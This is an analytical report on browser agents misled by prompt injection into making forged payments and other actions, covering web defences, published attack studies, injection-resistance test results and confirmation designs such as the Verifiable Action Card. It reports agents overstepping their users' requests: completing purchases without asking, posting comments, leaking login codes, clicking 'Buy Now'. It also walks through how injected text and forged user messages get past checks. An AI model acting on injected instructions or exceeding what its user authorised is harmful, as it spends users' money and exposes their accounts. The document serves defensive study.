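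*WebMCP*, a new draft interface from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, would let agents act on a page without clicking. The page offers "tools", which are functions with descriptions that an agent can read and call. A bank could offer a function for making a transfer, and the agent would call it with a payee and an amount instead of filling in the form. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) reported in June that Google was beginning public trials in Chrome 149.

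WebMCP is not on W3C's standards track, but W3C's reviewers are considering it. Minutes published by W3C (2026) show that the group had asked for architecture, privacy and security reviews, and that by 20 August the architecture reviewers had discussed the design but had not responded. Their entry for the proposal still listed the security and privacy questions as pending.

### Logging in again

Websites can also ask directly for proof that a person is present. The oldest method is to ask for the password again before a sensitive action, such as adding a payee or changing an email address. This stops an ordinary forged request, because a hostile page doesn't know the password. Zeller and Felten thought it too tiresome for every request, but many sites do it for a few.

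Entering the password shows that someone who knows it was there a moment ago. The password is the same for every payee, so it contains nothing about the payment. The user sees the payment details only if the site displays them beside the password box, and the site's server has to record which action the password was for.

Many sites also have a grace period after the user enters a password, during which they don't ask for it again. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, calls this "sudo mode". It lasts two hours and restarts with each sensitive action. This is convenient for a person changing several settings, but if an agent shares the session, one password entry also covers whatever the agent does during that period, including actions the user hasn't thought of.

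The person may not be needed even for the first prompt, because browsers store passwords and fill them in, and depending on the settings an agent may be able to use one without the user doing anything. Agents can also use other stored data. Iqbal reports that when researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop, in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

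One-time codes sent by email or text message have a similar weakness. Entering an emailed code proves that somebody could read the mailbox, and an agent in the user's browser often can. Iqbal also reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have led deployed agents to leak their users' one-time login codes. A code that appears only on a separate device is much harder for the agent to reach, though the user may still type it into the browser without knowing what it approves.

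### Presence and verification in WebAuthn

WebAuthn is W3C's standard for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, and it is the basis of passkeys. W3C made Level 2 a full Recommendation in April 2021 and has since been developing Level 3. When a user registers with a site, an authenticator creates a pair of keys, gives the public one to the site, and keeps the private one. The authenticator may be a small security key, a phone, or software on the user's computer.

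To log in or approve something, the site and the authenticator go through these steps:

1. The site's server sends a random value, the challenge, which it will accept only once.
2. The browser puts the challenge and the page's origin into a record *c* and passes a hash of *c*, a short fingerprint of its contents, to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator asks the user for a touch, a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan.
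4. The authenticator writes the outcome into its own data *a*, which also identifies the site, and signs both with the private key *k*:

   signature = Sign(*k*; *a*, hash(*c*))

5. The server verifies the signature with the public key, and checks the challenge, the origin and the outcome in *a*.

The authenticator's response includes two bits. The user presence bit means that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it, which anybody in the room could have done. The user verification bit means that the authenticator also recognised the user, by PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. The PIN or fingerprint stays on the device, and the server receives only the bit. Even user verification doesn't identify one individual for certain, because a couple may share a tablet and both register their fingerprints.

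A site can require user verification, prefer it or discourage it. The default is "preferred", which lets the authenticator sign after only a presence check. A bank that wants verification must therefore require it and check that the user-verified bit is set in the response. The bank still relies on the authenticator to set that bit correctly.

WebAuthn is a much stronger test than a trusted click. Its prompt usually comes from the operating system or from the trusted browser interface, meaning the parts of the browser window that web pages can't draw on or alter. An agent that can act only inside a web page can't press the prompt's buttons. An agent that controls the whole desktop might be able to press them, and could type a PIN if it had learned one, but it can't physically touch a sensor.

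A bank can link a WebAuthn challenge to a particular transfer in its records, so that the signature is valid only for that transfer. But an ordinary WebAuthn prompt shows only the name of the site and perhaps the account, so the user approves the transfer without seeing the payee or amount. A user who has just asked an agent to pay a bill will expect a prompt from the bank and will probably touch the sensor when it appears, even if the agent has entered the wrong payee.

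WebAuthn Level 1 had an optional extension that let a site send a short text, such as a description of a payment, for the authenticator to display and sign, but Level 2 dropped the extension.

### Signing the amount and the payee

Secure Payment Confirmation adds the display that WebAuthn lacks, but only for payments. W3C published it in June 2023 as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which it asks developers to try out a specification, and Chrome has supported it since 2021. A shop's page asks the browser to confirm a payment with a key the customer has registered with their bank. The browser opens its own window showing the payee, the amount and the card or account. If the customer agrees, the authenticator checks them as usual, and the record *c* that it signs contains those details as well as the challenge.

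The bank verifies the signature and compares the payee and amount that the customer saw and signed with the payment it has been asked to make. If someone changes either after the customer approves, the details no longer match and the bank can refuse the payment. But the shop's page supplies the payee's name and the browser doesn't verify it, so the bank must still check that the name belongs to the account receiving the money.

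European law requires something similar of banks without prescribing the technology. Under rules that have applied since September 2019, a customer who makes an electronic payment online must normally authenticate with two independent factors, for example a phone and a fingerprint. The process must produce a code that is specific to the amount and the payee. The rules call this dynamic linking, and they have four parts:

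- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the payment details from tampering while the customer views them. Many banks send a message to their app on the customer's phone, and the app shows the payment and asks for a fingerprint. The "code" may be a digital signature that the customer never sees.

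For the £40 electricity bill, a bank that worked this way would use the user's phone to show the payee's name from the injected text, and an agent confined to the browser couldn't alter it there. A user who read the name would have a fair chance of stopping the payment. The chance would be smaller if the attacker had an account whose name sounded like an electricity company, or if the user had asked only for the bill to be paid and never knew who the payee should be.

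European rules also let banks skip the check for many online payments of up to €30, payments to payees the customer has put on a trusted list, and later payments in a series of the same amount to the same payee. The customer has to authenticate to add a payee to the trusted list, but an agent could then pay that payee the wrong amount without the bank asking the customer to authenticate again.

Dynamic linking also applies only to payments. No such rule covers a public post, a change to an account's recovery address, or the registration of a billing address in Hossen's test. For those actions, the user depends on whatever confirmation the site or the agent's developer has chosen to build. The payment rule is written for a payer who is there to look at the details. For purchases an agent makes while its user is away, payment companies have proposed mandates that the user signs in advance.

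## Why an injected agent's request passes these checks

A browser agent paying a £40 electricity bill opens the bank's own payment page, fills in the form and presses the button, as the customer would. It does the same if it has picked up the wrong payee from another page, so the bank receives the same request except for the payee's details.

### The payment, step by step

Suppose the user is logged in at https://bank.example, and the agent has already read the injected text and accepted the payee it names. The payment then goes like this:

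1. The agent opens the bank's payment page by entering its address. No web page caused this request, so the browser sets Sec-Fetch-Site to "none" and attaches the session cookie, even a Strict one.
2. The bank's server finds the session and returns the payment form, with the session's CSRF token in a hidden field.
3. The agent types the payee from the injected text and £40 into the visible fields. It doesn't need to know that the token exists.
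4. The agent clicks the pay button. If the browser generates the click as mouse input, as Chromium's built-in agent does, the page very probably gets user activation as well.
5. The browser submits the form with the session cookie, the token, an Origin of https://bank.example and a Sec-Fetch-Site value of "same-origin".
6. The server finds all of these correct and sends £40 to the attacker.

A payment the user wanted would go through the same six steps, with different payee details in step 3.

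The agent might instead reach the bank by following a link on another site. The browser would then leave a Strict cookie off the first request, and the agent would see a logged-out page. This hardly slows the agent down, because the browser attaches the cookie as soon as the agent clicks a link within the bank's site.

| Check | What it examines | Why the two payments look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie, even if Strict | Whether the browser holds a valid session and the request started on the bank's site | The agent works in the user's browser and submits from the bank's page |
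| CSRF token | Whether the sender had a form issued for this session | The bank issued the form, and the browser returns the token with it |
| Origin and Referer | Which page sent the request | The bank's payment page sent both |
| Fetch metadata | How the sending page relates to the target, and sometimes whether a click triggered the request | Both are same-origin and follow a click |
| User activation and trusted clicks | Whether the page recently received real input | An agent's clicks register in the same way whoever the payee is |
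| Framing restrictions | Which sites may embed the bank's page | The agent opens the page in its own tab |
| Recent password entry | Whether someone entered the password a short time ago | One entry covers every payment in the grace period |
| Ordinary WebAuthn prompt | Whether a person approved at the authenticator | The user expects a prompt, and it doesn't show the payee |
| Signed payee and amount | Which details the person approved | They don't: the wrong payee appears on the display |

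Only the check that displays the payee gives the user a chance to notice the difference.

The other checks fail because they test for something a forger lacks. In CSRF, the attacker writes the whole request but has no token and can't make the request come from the bank's page. With an injected agent, the attacker supplies only the payee, and the user's browser supplies everything else, including the token, and sends the request from the bank's page. Hardy's customer did much the same by giving the compiler a file name and leaving the compiler to supply the permission.

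A bank can still refuse the payment because the payee is new or has a record of fraud, as it might if the user had typed the name. But the bank is then judging the payee, so it would miss an attacker with a clean account and might block an honest company that the user is paying for the first time.

### Requests the old defences still stop

The older checks still work against requests that a hostile page sends by itself. If an agent visits https://prizes.example and a script there submits a form to the bank, the bank rejects the request, just as it would if a person had opened the page.

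The bank also refuses the request if the agent presses a button on the hostile page that submits a form to the bank, because the request still comes from another site. To get a payment through, the attacker has to persuade the agent to go to the bank's own page and act there. Without the older checks, opening the hostile page would be enough, whether a person or an agent opened it.

The old rule that a GET request should never change anything matters more when an agent drives the browser. If a bank broke this rule, an attacker could trigger a change just by getting the agent to open one address. The browser would send the request with the user's cookies and a Sec-Fetch-Site value of "none", and Valsorda's rule for servers would allow it at the first step, which exempts safe methods such as GET.

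Keeping the user's logged-in sessions away from the agent protects the user. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) divide agents into those that run as extensions in the user's own browser, those that start a clean browser on the user's computer, and those that run in an isolated browser elsewhere. An extension inherits every open session, while a clean or remote browser starts with none, so an injected payment request from it reaches the bank without a login. This protection ends when the user logs in there, which they have to do before the agent can pay any bill. Some remote services then keep the login for later browser sessions.

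### What seven browsers let their agents do

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, by Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner, is the most systematic test of how agents and browser security interact. In late January and early February 2026, they tested the latest stable versions of seven browsers with agents, one of them in two modes. They built small websites on separate domains, manually asked each agent questions about the sites, and recorded what it read and did. For example, one page said that Alice liked cats, and the agent's answers showed whether it had also read what an embedded page said about her.

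Four of their questions relate most directly to forged actions. A cross-origin frame is a page from one origin embedded in a page from another.

| Agent | Reads cross-origin frames? | Types into a page if the user asks? | Typed text when the page asked? | Runs its own scripts in pages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission | No |
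| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

All the agents could see pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in agent mode first needed a setting changed. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome also read passwords that the page showed only as dots. Copilot ignored frames but freely read several tabs from different origins at once. Brave Leo AI, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome read several such tabs at once only with the user's permission.

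A "no" in the table can mean either that the software gives the agent no way to do something or that the model refused to do it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not always tell which. Firefox's agent clearly had no way to do it, because it received only a fixed prompt, visible to the user, with the text of the outer page. Chrome's Auto Browse, Claude for Chrome and Comet could type into pages but refused to follow an instruction placed in a page in a simple test. Those refusals came from the model's training, so a better-written injection might have succeeded.

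The researchers combined these abilities into attacks. In the data theft attack, a page contains a frame from another site, and the user asks the agent for a summary. Injected text leads the agent to include the frame's content in the summary and enter it into a form that goes to the attacker. This worked on Atlas in agent mode, both for sending the frame's data to the outer page and for sending the outer page's data to the frame. University of Washington researchers compared it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

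The older defences can help against a malicious outer page, which can steal only from a site that lets others frame it and whose cookies the browser sends inside the frame. A bank can prevent both. But these settings don't help if the bank's own page includes a malicious frame, such as an advertisement, because they only control who may embed the bank.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had the abilities the theft requires, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner had no working injection for them. In their second attack, action forgery, a page on one site gets the agent to fill in and submit a form on another, as in the bank example. They had no working injection for this attack either, but they argue from the agents' abilities that it is possible on these three agents and Atlas once an injection succeeds. They demonstrated the forgery only with Claude for Chrome, and without injected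 text to trigger it.

That demonstration used Claude's ability, as an extension with access to all sites, to run scripts in any page or frame. A request from a script inside the bank's page would carry the bank's own origin and could include the token, as in cross-site scripting. As a simpler safeguard, Anthropic at the time blocked the agent entirely from sensitive sites, including banks.

A third attack needs no injection. Several agents remembered content from earlier pages and mixed it into later answers. If a user once visited a fake bank site with a false telephone number, the agent might later give that number as the bank's. The same could happen with a payee's account details, days after the user closed the page they came from.

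OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete injection attack. The objection has some force, since in the simple test the user's own prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions. But the study examined what protects the user once an injection succeeds, and for action forgery it found little beyond the model's own resistance. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent substantive replies. Anthropic and Mozilla's Firefox team did not respond. The paper says Perplexity had not replied either, but the University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had declined the report.

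### Attacks since then, and before

In April 2026 Roesner and Kohlbrenner were still advising users to be especially careful with Claude for Chrome. Anthropic has since made the product, now named Claude in Chrome, generally available, and its models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. But later work has produced some of the working injections that the study lacked.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise the customer reviews on a page. Content on the page led the agent to click the "Buy Now" button, which it took for a link to more of a review. The demonstration also included a confirmation dialog for the user. The agent had not decided to buy anything, so asking it what it meant to do would not have revealed the purchase.

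PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes attacks that redirected ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome across services where the user was logged in. The attacks reached email, files and accounts, and approval prompts did not always stop them. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, reports no confirmation that criminals have used the attacks widely.

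Such attacks appeared soon after agentic browsers did. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed an attack on Comet in which the user had only asked for a summary of a page. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reported that the security company had exploited several agentic browsers, with results ranging from false information to data leaks between sites. It compared the attacks to CSRF and cross-site scripting, and traced them to poor isolation between the agent and the sites it visits.

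The browser's defences do not catch this kind of attack, as Shapira and colleagues explain. They placed text in comments on a test website and sent four agents there on ordinary tasks, such as summarising the page. OpenAI's Operator, for example, posted a comment as a logged-in user who had asked it to handle a summary "end-to-end". When the request lacked that phrase, the researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without asking the user.

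In their analysis, each defence guards against something the attack doesn't use:

- **Content-Security-Policy** lets a site list the sources its scripts may come from, but the attack adds no script. The agent's own software reads the text.
- **Filters for cross-site scripting** remove code from comments and reviews. An instruction in ordinary English contains no code.
- **The same-origin policy** restricts scripts in web pages, while an agent can move between sites and tabs as a user can.
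- **Session management** keeps login details away from attackers. The attacker doesn't need them if the agent is already logged in, and some agents can log in with details the browser has stored.
- **File isolation** prevents web pages from reading the user's files, but some agents run as programs with their own access to them.

The attacks succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials across several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those models are now long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The analysis of the defences is less dated, because none of it depends on how easily a model is fooled.

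Ordinary web deception, which criminals designed for people, can also mislead an agent without injected instructions. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier work overlooked it. The paper lists 20 attacks of both kinds and reports carrying out 18 of them. Ten established web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form, and 14 attacks chosen for a wider test worked across four models. The paper describes the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish the steps of its task from an attack. In the electricity bill example, a model trained to ignore instructions on web pages might still pay a convincing fake invoice that contains no instructions.

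### Models that refuse injections

Teaching models to ignore injected text is the most direct defense against all these attacks, and test results increasingly support it. If it works, an agent will rarely submit the wrong payment, and the bank will have less need to detect one.

In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a report of its tests of the model. Anthropic found that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, including in browser use. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison 2026). According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent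 against the earlier Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has continued to test newer models for injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, reports a further improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on injection in the November card.

In February, VentureBeat reported how often attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it controlled a graphical interface. A single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, so the success rate depended on the setting as well as the model.

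The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, about 95 per cent of attackers would succeed within 15 tries. The actual rise is slower, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. Repetition is also easy on the web, because an attacker who places text on a popular page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it.

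Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They can't be a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the test left out. For its earlier browser tests, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques. This is much harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, though it still starts from techniques already known to work.

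A product can also score differently from the model it is built on. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, tested several models inside different harnesses, the supporting software that shows pages to the model and carries out its actions. They paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task, because an agent that fails to carry out an attack may be unable to use the page. Attacks succeeded 32.55 per cent of the time on open-source agents. That figure combines injections with deceptive pages and harmful requests from users, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's. Commercial agents did better but remained vulnerable. The harness, the model and the combination of the two all had clear effects on the outcome.

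Better models reduce the number of injected payments a bank receives, but the bank still can't tell from a particular request which model sent it or whether that model was misled. Even if only one in 10,000 agent payments were injected, the bank would have no way to identify it.

### Claims a model cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that there is a limit to what training can do. Most defences treat an injection as an instruction hidden in data, whereas they focus on whether an action is appropriate, which they say often depends on facts the agent has to take from someone else. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if that claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false.

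Their proof considers two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things. In one the claim is true and acting is right, and in the other it is false and acting is wrong. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability *q* in both. Its chance of wrongly refusing a genuine request plus its chance of wrongly obeying a false one is then

(1 − *q*) + *q* = 1

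Training can change *q*, which trades one kind of mistake for the other, but it can't reduce the sum.

The proof does not show that such pairs of situations always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their existence depends on what the agent can verify, for example by asking the user, consulting outside records or cryptographically checking who sent a message. They argue that no set of checks will cover every claim an attacker can invent, and that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

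In the bank example, the user named the electricity company, so the agent has enough information to reject any other payee, and a good enough model would always do so. The argument applies if the user only asks the agent to pay the electricity bill. The agent must then take the payee from a page or an email, and a false bill can look exactly like a real one. Likewise, the user never chose the web address in Hossen's billing test. The title's "always" is therefore too strong for narrow tasks with explicit details, but reasonable for the vague requests people make to save themselves trouble.

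None of the experiments involved a browser. In one, the user of an email assistant asked for something that didn't authorise sending email, and the attacker's emails tried to make the assistant send one anyway. The original emails succeeded in 0.67 per cent of 150 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ran the assistant, then rewrote them, raising the success rate to 96.7 per cent. It had three separate runs of up to 15 rounds for each scenario, and was given the assistant's standing instructions and feedback on each attempt. Most of the successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real. The best of them also worked unchanged on other companies' models, at rates from 63.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

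These models are older than Opus 5, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between 0.67 and 96.7 per cent, for the same model and task, shows that a low score on fixed attacks can be a poor guide to how a model will hold up against a patient attacker.

Another experiment compared Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections. The user asked only for a summary, but the emails claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama wrongly sent a reply in 54.0 per cent of cases and SecAlign in 88.2 per cent. Both sent replies almost as often when the email made no such claim, so the errors came as much from exceeding the user's request as from accepting the false claim.

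On a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything. But when told to report suspicious injections, SecAlign flagged only 54.6 per cent of the set, compared with 89.8 per cent for Llama. At least for this model, training to resist injections did not make it better at recognising what the user had authorised.

### Forged instructions from the user

All of this assumes that the initial instruction came from the user, but a browser extension may be able to interfere with that instruction too. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

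An extension that could write to the agent's input could enter a request to pay the attacker, without hiding any text in a web page, and the agent would treat the request as the user's. Resistance to injection would not help, because the model would be right to follow instructions from that source. A system that compared the payment with the user's recorded task would find that they matched.

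## Asking the user to confirm the action that will run

Banks that show the payee and amount protect only payments. An agent's developer can protect other actions by making the agent stop and ask the user before it does anything with serious consequences. The main browser agents all do this in some form.

### When current agents stop

Auto browse, the agent in Google's Chrome, shows the user a plan and starts work only after the user accepts it. It may then hand the browser back to the user for some steps, such as completing a financial transaction, accepting terms of service or creating an account. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits web forms, schedules events, or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. It also needs the user's permission before Google's password manager signs it in to a site, and it never receives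 the password.

Google itself uses the words "may" and "aims to", and descriptions differ on how firm these stops are. According to 9to5Google, Chrome recognises sensitive sites from a fixed list, not by the model's judgement, but before a purchase or a message the agent "will try to pause". Google Cloud says that Chrome itself enforces the stops by requiring human approval before any high-stakes action. In either case, something has to recognise the action as high-stakes before Chrome can hold it back. Google tells users on its help page that they are responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

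OpenAI's rules for when the agent must ask the user differ between products. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps its own logins, asks in the chat before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website does not cover these actions, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app asks before it uses each new website, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It also asks before sharing personal information, buying something or deleting things. OpenAI applies the same rule when a website offers the agent its own tools.

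OpenAI offers an extension that lets its Codex agent work in the user's own Chrome for tasks that need the user's existing logins. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a prompt for each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat or permanently, and a further setting turns these prompts off. The permission applies to a host, such as example.com, so permission to use a bank's website does not depend on who the payee is.

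OpenAI has retired some of the products that researchers tested. It scheduled the Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026. It has also withdrawn ChatGPT agent, whose "watch mode" required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action in the newer side panel. In the older panel, it asks the user to approve a plan and a list of sites, then works within them. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks what it considers unsafe, and asks the user when it needs to. The third mode skips the questions and the automatic review. In all three, the guide says Claude needs explicit permission before it changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters potentially sensitive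 information on a website.

Anthropic also prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases or financial transactions in any mode, so it should refuse to pay the electricity bill. But the ban works only if the agent identifies the action as a purchase, and it failed to do so when it clicked "Buy Now" in the review-page attack.

Perplexity's Comet asks permission before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data from a page, and the user's answer applies to the rest of the task, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*. So the user agrees before knowing which forms the agent will fill in. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that Comet also pauses before it logs in or makes a purchase.

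The help pages from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic explain when the agent asks for confirmation, but not where the description of the action comes from. If the web page or the model supplies that description, the user may approve one action while the browser carries out another.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, propose taking the description from the form that the browser is about to submit. In their notation, an ordinary confirmation prompt shows the user

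σ = *f*(ℓ, *m*)

where ℓ is a label on the page and *m* is text written by the model. An attacker can influence both. The card instead shows

σ = *g*(θ(*a*), *I*)

where θ(*a*) is what the action *a* will really do (the type of action, the target, the recipient and the amount) and *I* is the instruction the user typed.

They built the card into a working browser based on Chromium. Its agent reads each page as a numbered list of buttons and fields, and the card's software works around it in five steps:

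1. **Mark the page's text.** Before the model reads a page, the software wraps everything from it, including button labels, in a notice that the content is untrusted. The model may still follow the text, so the later steps don't rely on the notice.
2. **Read the form.** Just before the agent clicks, the software finds the form that the button belongs to. It reads the host that will receive the request, the recipient, the amount and the name of any uploaded file, including values in hidden fields. If a button labelled as saving a draft would in fact make a transfer, the card describes a transfer.
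3. **Assess the risk.** Fixed rules decide whether the click commits the user to something, for example because it submits a form by POST. The risk becomes "elevated" if the user never mentioned the outside recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information, such as a summary.
4. **Show the card.** The details appear in the trusted browser interface, where the page can't cover or restyle them. The card shows whether they came from the user or from a page. "Deny" is the most prominent button, and an elevated risk adds a warning banner. If all the details came from the user, a single tap is enough.
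5. **Check the outgoing request.** The software records the recipient and amount that the user approved and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. It ignores differences in spacing or capital letters. If the payee or the sum has changed, it stops the request and shows the card again.

None of this needs an extra call to the model. The software that fills in the card reads the form directly, so a misled model can't change the description.

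### The £40 payment with the card

Suppose the user named the electricity company and the amount, but the agent entered a payee from the injected text. When the agent clicks the pay button, the software reads the bank's form. The host is bank.example and the amount is £40, as expected, but the payee doesn't appear in the user's instruction. The confirmation card shows the payee's name with a warning that it came from a page. If the user presses "Deny", the request never reaches the bank.

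The last step covers the case where the agent enters the right payee but a script on the page replaces it after the user approves. The outgoing request then no longer matches what the user approved, so the software stops it.

The published procedure could have trouble with real bank forms because it keeps only one recipient value, while a payment form often has both a name and an account number. If the software picks up the account number, a legitimate payment may also trigger the warning, since few users type a company's account number into their instruction. If it picks up the name, the user can't check which account will receive the money.

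Whether the rules detect a commitment also depends on how the site is built. They cover forms, submit buttons and keyboard shortcuts that send a message. But some sites use a script to send a payment when the user clicks an ordinary element outside any form. Under the published rules, that click would not bring up the card.

The confirmation card helps less if the user asked only to pay the electricity bill. The payee and the amount then both come from a web page, so the card shows the same warning for a legitimate payment as for an attacker's.

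A request can also stay the same while its effect changes. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". For example, a bank's form might submit only a saved payee's nickname, and someone might change the account behind that nickname after the user approves. Comparing the approved request with the one sent would not reveal the change. The paper proposes binding the approval to the effect instead, using software that does a dry run of risky actions.

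### Tests with a simulated user

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks), using pages on their own server. The attacks included hidden recipients, inflated amounts, misleading labels and injected text. The server recorded which forms it received, so the results don't depend on the agent's report of what it did.

The experiment compared four conditions: no confirmation, an ordinary prompt based on the page's label, the full card, and the card without its first step, which marks the page's text. The results below are combined across five models.

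| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without marked page text | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary prompt stopped very few attacks, while the card stopped all of them without causing any legitimate task to fail. With the card in place, the agents still reached the harmful step in 76 per cent of the attacks, so the models' own caution explains little of the result. The protection came from reading the form and applying the risk rules, since marking the page's text made no measurable difference to attack success.

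Without confirmation, attack success ranged from 68 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven trials across all conditions. One passage of the paper puts the lower end at 80 per cent, but the results table supports 68. In a separate run on GPT-4.1, with ten trials per condition, attack success was 80 per cent without the confirmation card and 0 per cent with it.

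Some passages in the paper seem to describe an earlier version of the study, with ten scenarios or a shorter list of models. The paper also calls all five models in the main test open-weight (anyone can download them), but Gemini 2.5 Flash is not.

The sample is small. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120B account for 248 of the 293 trials, and the trials of the other three models come from an earlier pilot on some of the scenarios. Three runs of all 24 scenarios in four conditions should give 288 trials per model, but Irshad and colleagues count 133 for Gemini and 115 for gpt-oss. They leave out trials in which the agent did nothing, for example because the model's provider limited requests. If the remaining trials were spread evenly, the full card was tested against about 40 attacks. Zero successes in 40 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.

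These tests used a short program in place of a human user, and it followed a different rule for each kind of prompt. With the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the description contained one of five words, such as "delete" or "pay", and the user's task did not contain that word. With the card, it refused whenever the risk was elevated and approved everything else.

The program therefore never had to detect a wrong payee. The 0 per cent figure means that the risk rules and the final check caught every attack that got that far, but a real user who sometimes ignored the warning would let some through. The simulated user followed a different rule with the card than with the ordinary prompt, so the gap between 72 and 0 per cent may not be due only to the accuracy of the display. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the display, arguing that the prompt and the card differ only in what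 the user sees. They plan a study with people to measure how many attacks users catch and how quickly they tire of the prompts.

The legitimate tasks were also fairly easy for the rules to handle. They either had no outside recipient or had instructions that stated the recipient and the amount. If the instruction had been to pay the electricity bill without naming the company, the rules would have raised the warning even on a legitimate page, and the simulated user would have refused the payment.

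The paper describes only one scenario as changing the payee after approval. The card stopped that attack, while the ordinary prompt did not. The paper leaves a systematic evaluation of changing pages to future work, so this one result is limited evidence that the card works against them.

### Consent integrity

The card applies a principle that *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls consent integrity. Weng developed it for coding agents, which run commands on the user's computer and often ask permission in their own words. When security researchers showed that an attacker could falsify those words, the vendors they contacted treated this as a threat their products were not meant to resist.

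Similar problems arose earlier with digital signatures, where a screen might show one document while the computer signed another. Some hardware wallets, devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, avoid this by showing the transaction on their own screen. Weng's definition adapts the idea to agents and has four conditions:

- Software outside the agent describes the action from the action itself, not from what the agent writes about it.
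- The description includes everything relevant to security, such as where data will go and what the action will delete.
- The description and the user's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't alter or answer by itself.
- The approval is valid only for that exact action.

No software can meet the second condition for every command, because some programs are too opaque to analyse. Weng therefore sets a weaker goal. The software should show every dangerous fact it can establish, and when it can't classify an action, it should label the action "uninspectable" or high-risk rather than present it as safe.

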